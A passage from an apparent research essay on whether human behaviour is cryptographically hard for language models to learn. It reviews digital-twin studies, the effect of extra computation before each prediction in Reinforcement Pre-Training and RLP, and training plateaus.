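Peng and colleagues also criticise the earlier studies because both relied on well-known surveys and experiments that may have been in the language model's training data. The interview transcripts are not public either, so nobody else can check how closely they resemble the test questions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality tests. Models that read a person's writing often achieved a low average error by staying close to typical scores, and only GPT-4 showed reasonably convincing signs of predicting individuals' scores, on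 some traits.

The twin studies use fixed tests with bounded scores, which Aiyer and colleagues showed can be measured precisely from samples. The studies are therefore reliable evidence that current twins fail simple tests. But a twin can fail because it has too little information about the person or uses that information badly, so the failures are weak evidence of cryptographic limits.

### More computation before each prediction

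We can test more directly whether part of the remaining loss comes from limited computation by letting the predictor compute for longer before each prediction, while keeping the text and everything it has seen the same. If its loss on new human writing falls, some of the earlier loss was not due to randomness.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, came close to this. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model, which could already reason in writing, on about 4,400 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. At hard-to-predict places in this text, the model wrote out a chain of thought and then predicted the next token. It received a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning strengthened the chains of thought that led to correct predictions.

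The test used 200 held-out samples, at positions where the original model had been uncertain. At the least demanding threshold of uncertainty, the original model predicted 41.6% of tokens correctly without thinking, and the trained model predicted 45.1% after thinking. Accuracy rose from 29.5% to 33.6% at a stricter threshold, and from 20.4% to 23.8% at the strictest. The gain matched that of moving to a model with more than twice as many parameters. When the original model thought first without special training, its accuracy was about 3% or less, so extra computation didn't help unless the model had learned to use it.

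The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because the trained model had seen the extra mathematical texts and the original model had not, so some of the gain may come from data. A clean comparison would use a model trained on the same texts to predict without thinking. Dong and colleagues trained such a model, but they report how well it solves problems (much worse than before), not how well it predicts text. Accuracy also differs from log loss, since it counts only whether the single best guess was right. And solutions to mathematical problems are an unusually favourable kind of human writing, because a reader who does the calculation can often work out what comes next.

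In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) reward each chain of thought with the log probability that the model gives to the true next token after thinking, minus the log probability from a slightly older copy of the model that doesn't think. They prove that the expected reward equals the reduction in log loss on the next token. For example, if thinking raises the probability of the true token from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is one bit.

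If anything, the reward understates what thinking could achieve. Suppose one line of thought leads the model to give the true token a probability of 0.9, and another, equally likely one leads it to give 0.1. The average loss is about 1.74 bits. A predictor that averages the two probabilities gives the token 0.5 and has a loss of 1 bit, but it has to run many chains of thought for each prediction.

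The main results are scores on mathematics and science tests. With equal amounts of computing, a small model trained in this way on 170 million tokens averaged 43.4%, compared with 38.0% for ordinary training on 6 billion tokens. So thinking during training lets a model learn more from a given amount of text, but these scores don't measure how much of the loss on human writing it removes. The average reward on unseen human writing would answer that question. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a more recent method, which trains a model to think before it predicts a whole stretch of text instead of a single token.

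*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) provides similar evidence about individual people. It uses the pricing questions of Twin-2K-500, where a model acting as a person's "twin" has to predict how that person responds to product prices. The method first works out from the questions what might matter, then searches the person's other answers for relevant evidence. In 600 test cases, its exact accuracy was higher than that of a simpler twin given the person's whole survey, at 62.3% versus 57.3% against people's answers in one wave of the survey and 62.6% versus 55.8% in another. Both twins used the same model and the same facts about each person, so part of the simpler twin's error came from how it processed the facts and not from the person's randomness.

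These results make it likely that some of the loss of ordinary predictors comes from limited computation, at least for mathematical text and survey answers. However, they don't bring us closer to finding cryptographic hardness in human behaviour. A few thousand tokens of thought or a better search through a questionnaire is a feasible amount of computation, so an efficient algorithm can find the same structure, and that structure is not hard to learn in the sense of the theorems.

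### Successes and plateaus

A very good predictor of human choices wouldn't rule out that some part of behaviour is cryptographically hard to learn. Suppose that one yes-or-no choice in a thousand depends on a secret but looks like a fair coin toss to any efficient observer. The best efficient predictor then has an excess loss of only 0.001 bits per choice, far less than the differences between the models of Oh and Gobet. But a record of 10,000 choices contains about ten of these, so an efficient imitator gets them all right about once in a thousand attempts. Given the secret, the total variation distance between the imitator's and the person's distributions over the whole record is about 0.999.

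A plateau in training loss doesn't prove that human behaviour is hard to learn. Loss may stop falling because the rest is random, because the record lacks facts that shaped the behaviour, or because the training method doesn't suit the structure. In the experiment with the parity of 50 bits, the method was unsuitable. The last bit was predictable without much computation, but next-token training failed to learn it. Those failures alone could have made the bit look random, yet reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers rapidly improved the same models.

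Psychology has similar cases. Oh and Gobet recount that Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on about 13,000 problems in which people chose between risky options, and that it captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. Some of the behaviour those theories had to treat as noise was therefore predictable.

To show that some ordinary behaviour is hard to learn, we would need to know how it is produced, as we do for digital signatures. By the theorem of Naor and Rothblum, a person whom no efficient observer could learn to impersonate would amount to a one-way function, assuming that an efficient program can simulate the person. Cryptographers build such functions with great care, and early attempts were often easy to break. It would be surprising if habits and moods, which nobody designed to resist analysis, were as hard to analyse across much of a person's life.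 This is only a plausibility argument, and it is weakest for the behaviour that matters to near-exact imitation, namely rare utterances that depend on a long, private chain of thought.
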